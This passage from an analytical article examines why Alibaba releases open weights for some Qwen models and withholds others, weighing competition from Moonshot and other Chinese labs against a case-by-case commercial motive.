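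Alibaba had also fallen somewhat behind in open models. While it kept its best models closed, Moonshot and Zhipu had taken turns having the best open one. At the start of August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, but Alibaba is not among the seven companies Zhang names as their developers. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst Zhang interviewed, argued that open weights attract developers faster than an API and give a company more lasting advantages. Alibaba may have reached the same conclusion.

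But rivals' open releases did not always lead Alibaba to release its own weights. On 20 April, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6, and on the same day Alibaba released Qwen3.6-Max-Preview without its weights. Alibaba then kept Qwen3.7-Max closed too. In November, it withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, even though Moonshot seems to have published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Qwen team compared the two models on how well they predict text, which normally requires the weights. Competition from Moonshot may have been necessary for the open release of Qwen3.8-Max, but it clearly wasn't sufficient.

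Competition may also explain part of the difference between text and audio. Alibaba faced several strong open Chinese models in text, but in spoken conversation it competed partly with its own older Qwen3-Omni, since NVIDIA's open Nemotron model couldn't generate speech.

### Case by case

The remaining possibility is that Alibaba decides separately for each model. This fits all the releases only because it would fit any set of releases. It becomes more useful if we ask what Alibaba might be considering each time.

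The terms suggest that Alibaba tries to keep something to sell with each generation. It kept all of Qwen4-Max for its own services. It published the text part of Qwen3.8-Max but sold the vision part, and it reserved the right to charge large hosts. It released the weights of Flash-Next but required every commercial host to get permission. Only the models small enough to run on a single good computer came without such conditions, and Alibaba probably couldn't have earned much from those.

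Other Chinese companies do something similar. According to the article from Tencent's news service, MiniMax published its video model H3 in August but kept some of the features that most affect video quality exclusive to its cloud service.

On this account, Alibaba decides whether to release a model's weights based on how much money the model could make and what Alibaba would gain from the release. Publishing Qwen3.8-Max put Alibaba back among the leading open developers just after Kimi K3 had drawn attention away from it. By November, Alibaba already had that reputation and could satisfy most developers with a 35-billion-parameter model. This explanation is a guess about motives that Alibaba has not confirmed. It would seem less likely if Alibaba published Qwen4-Max without new pressure from a rival, or released a small Omni model under Apache 2.0.
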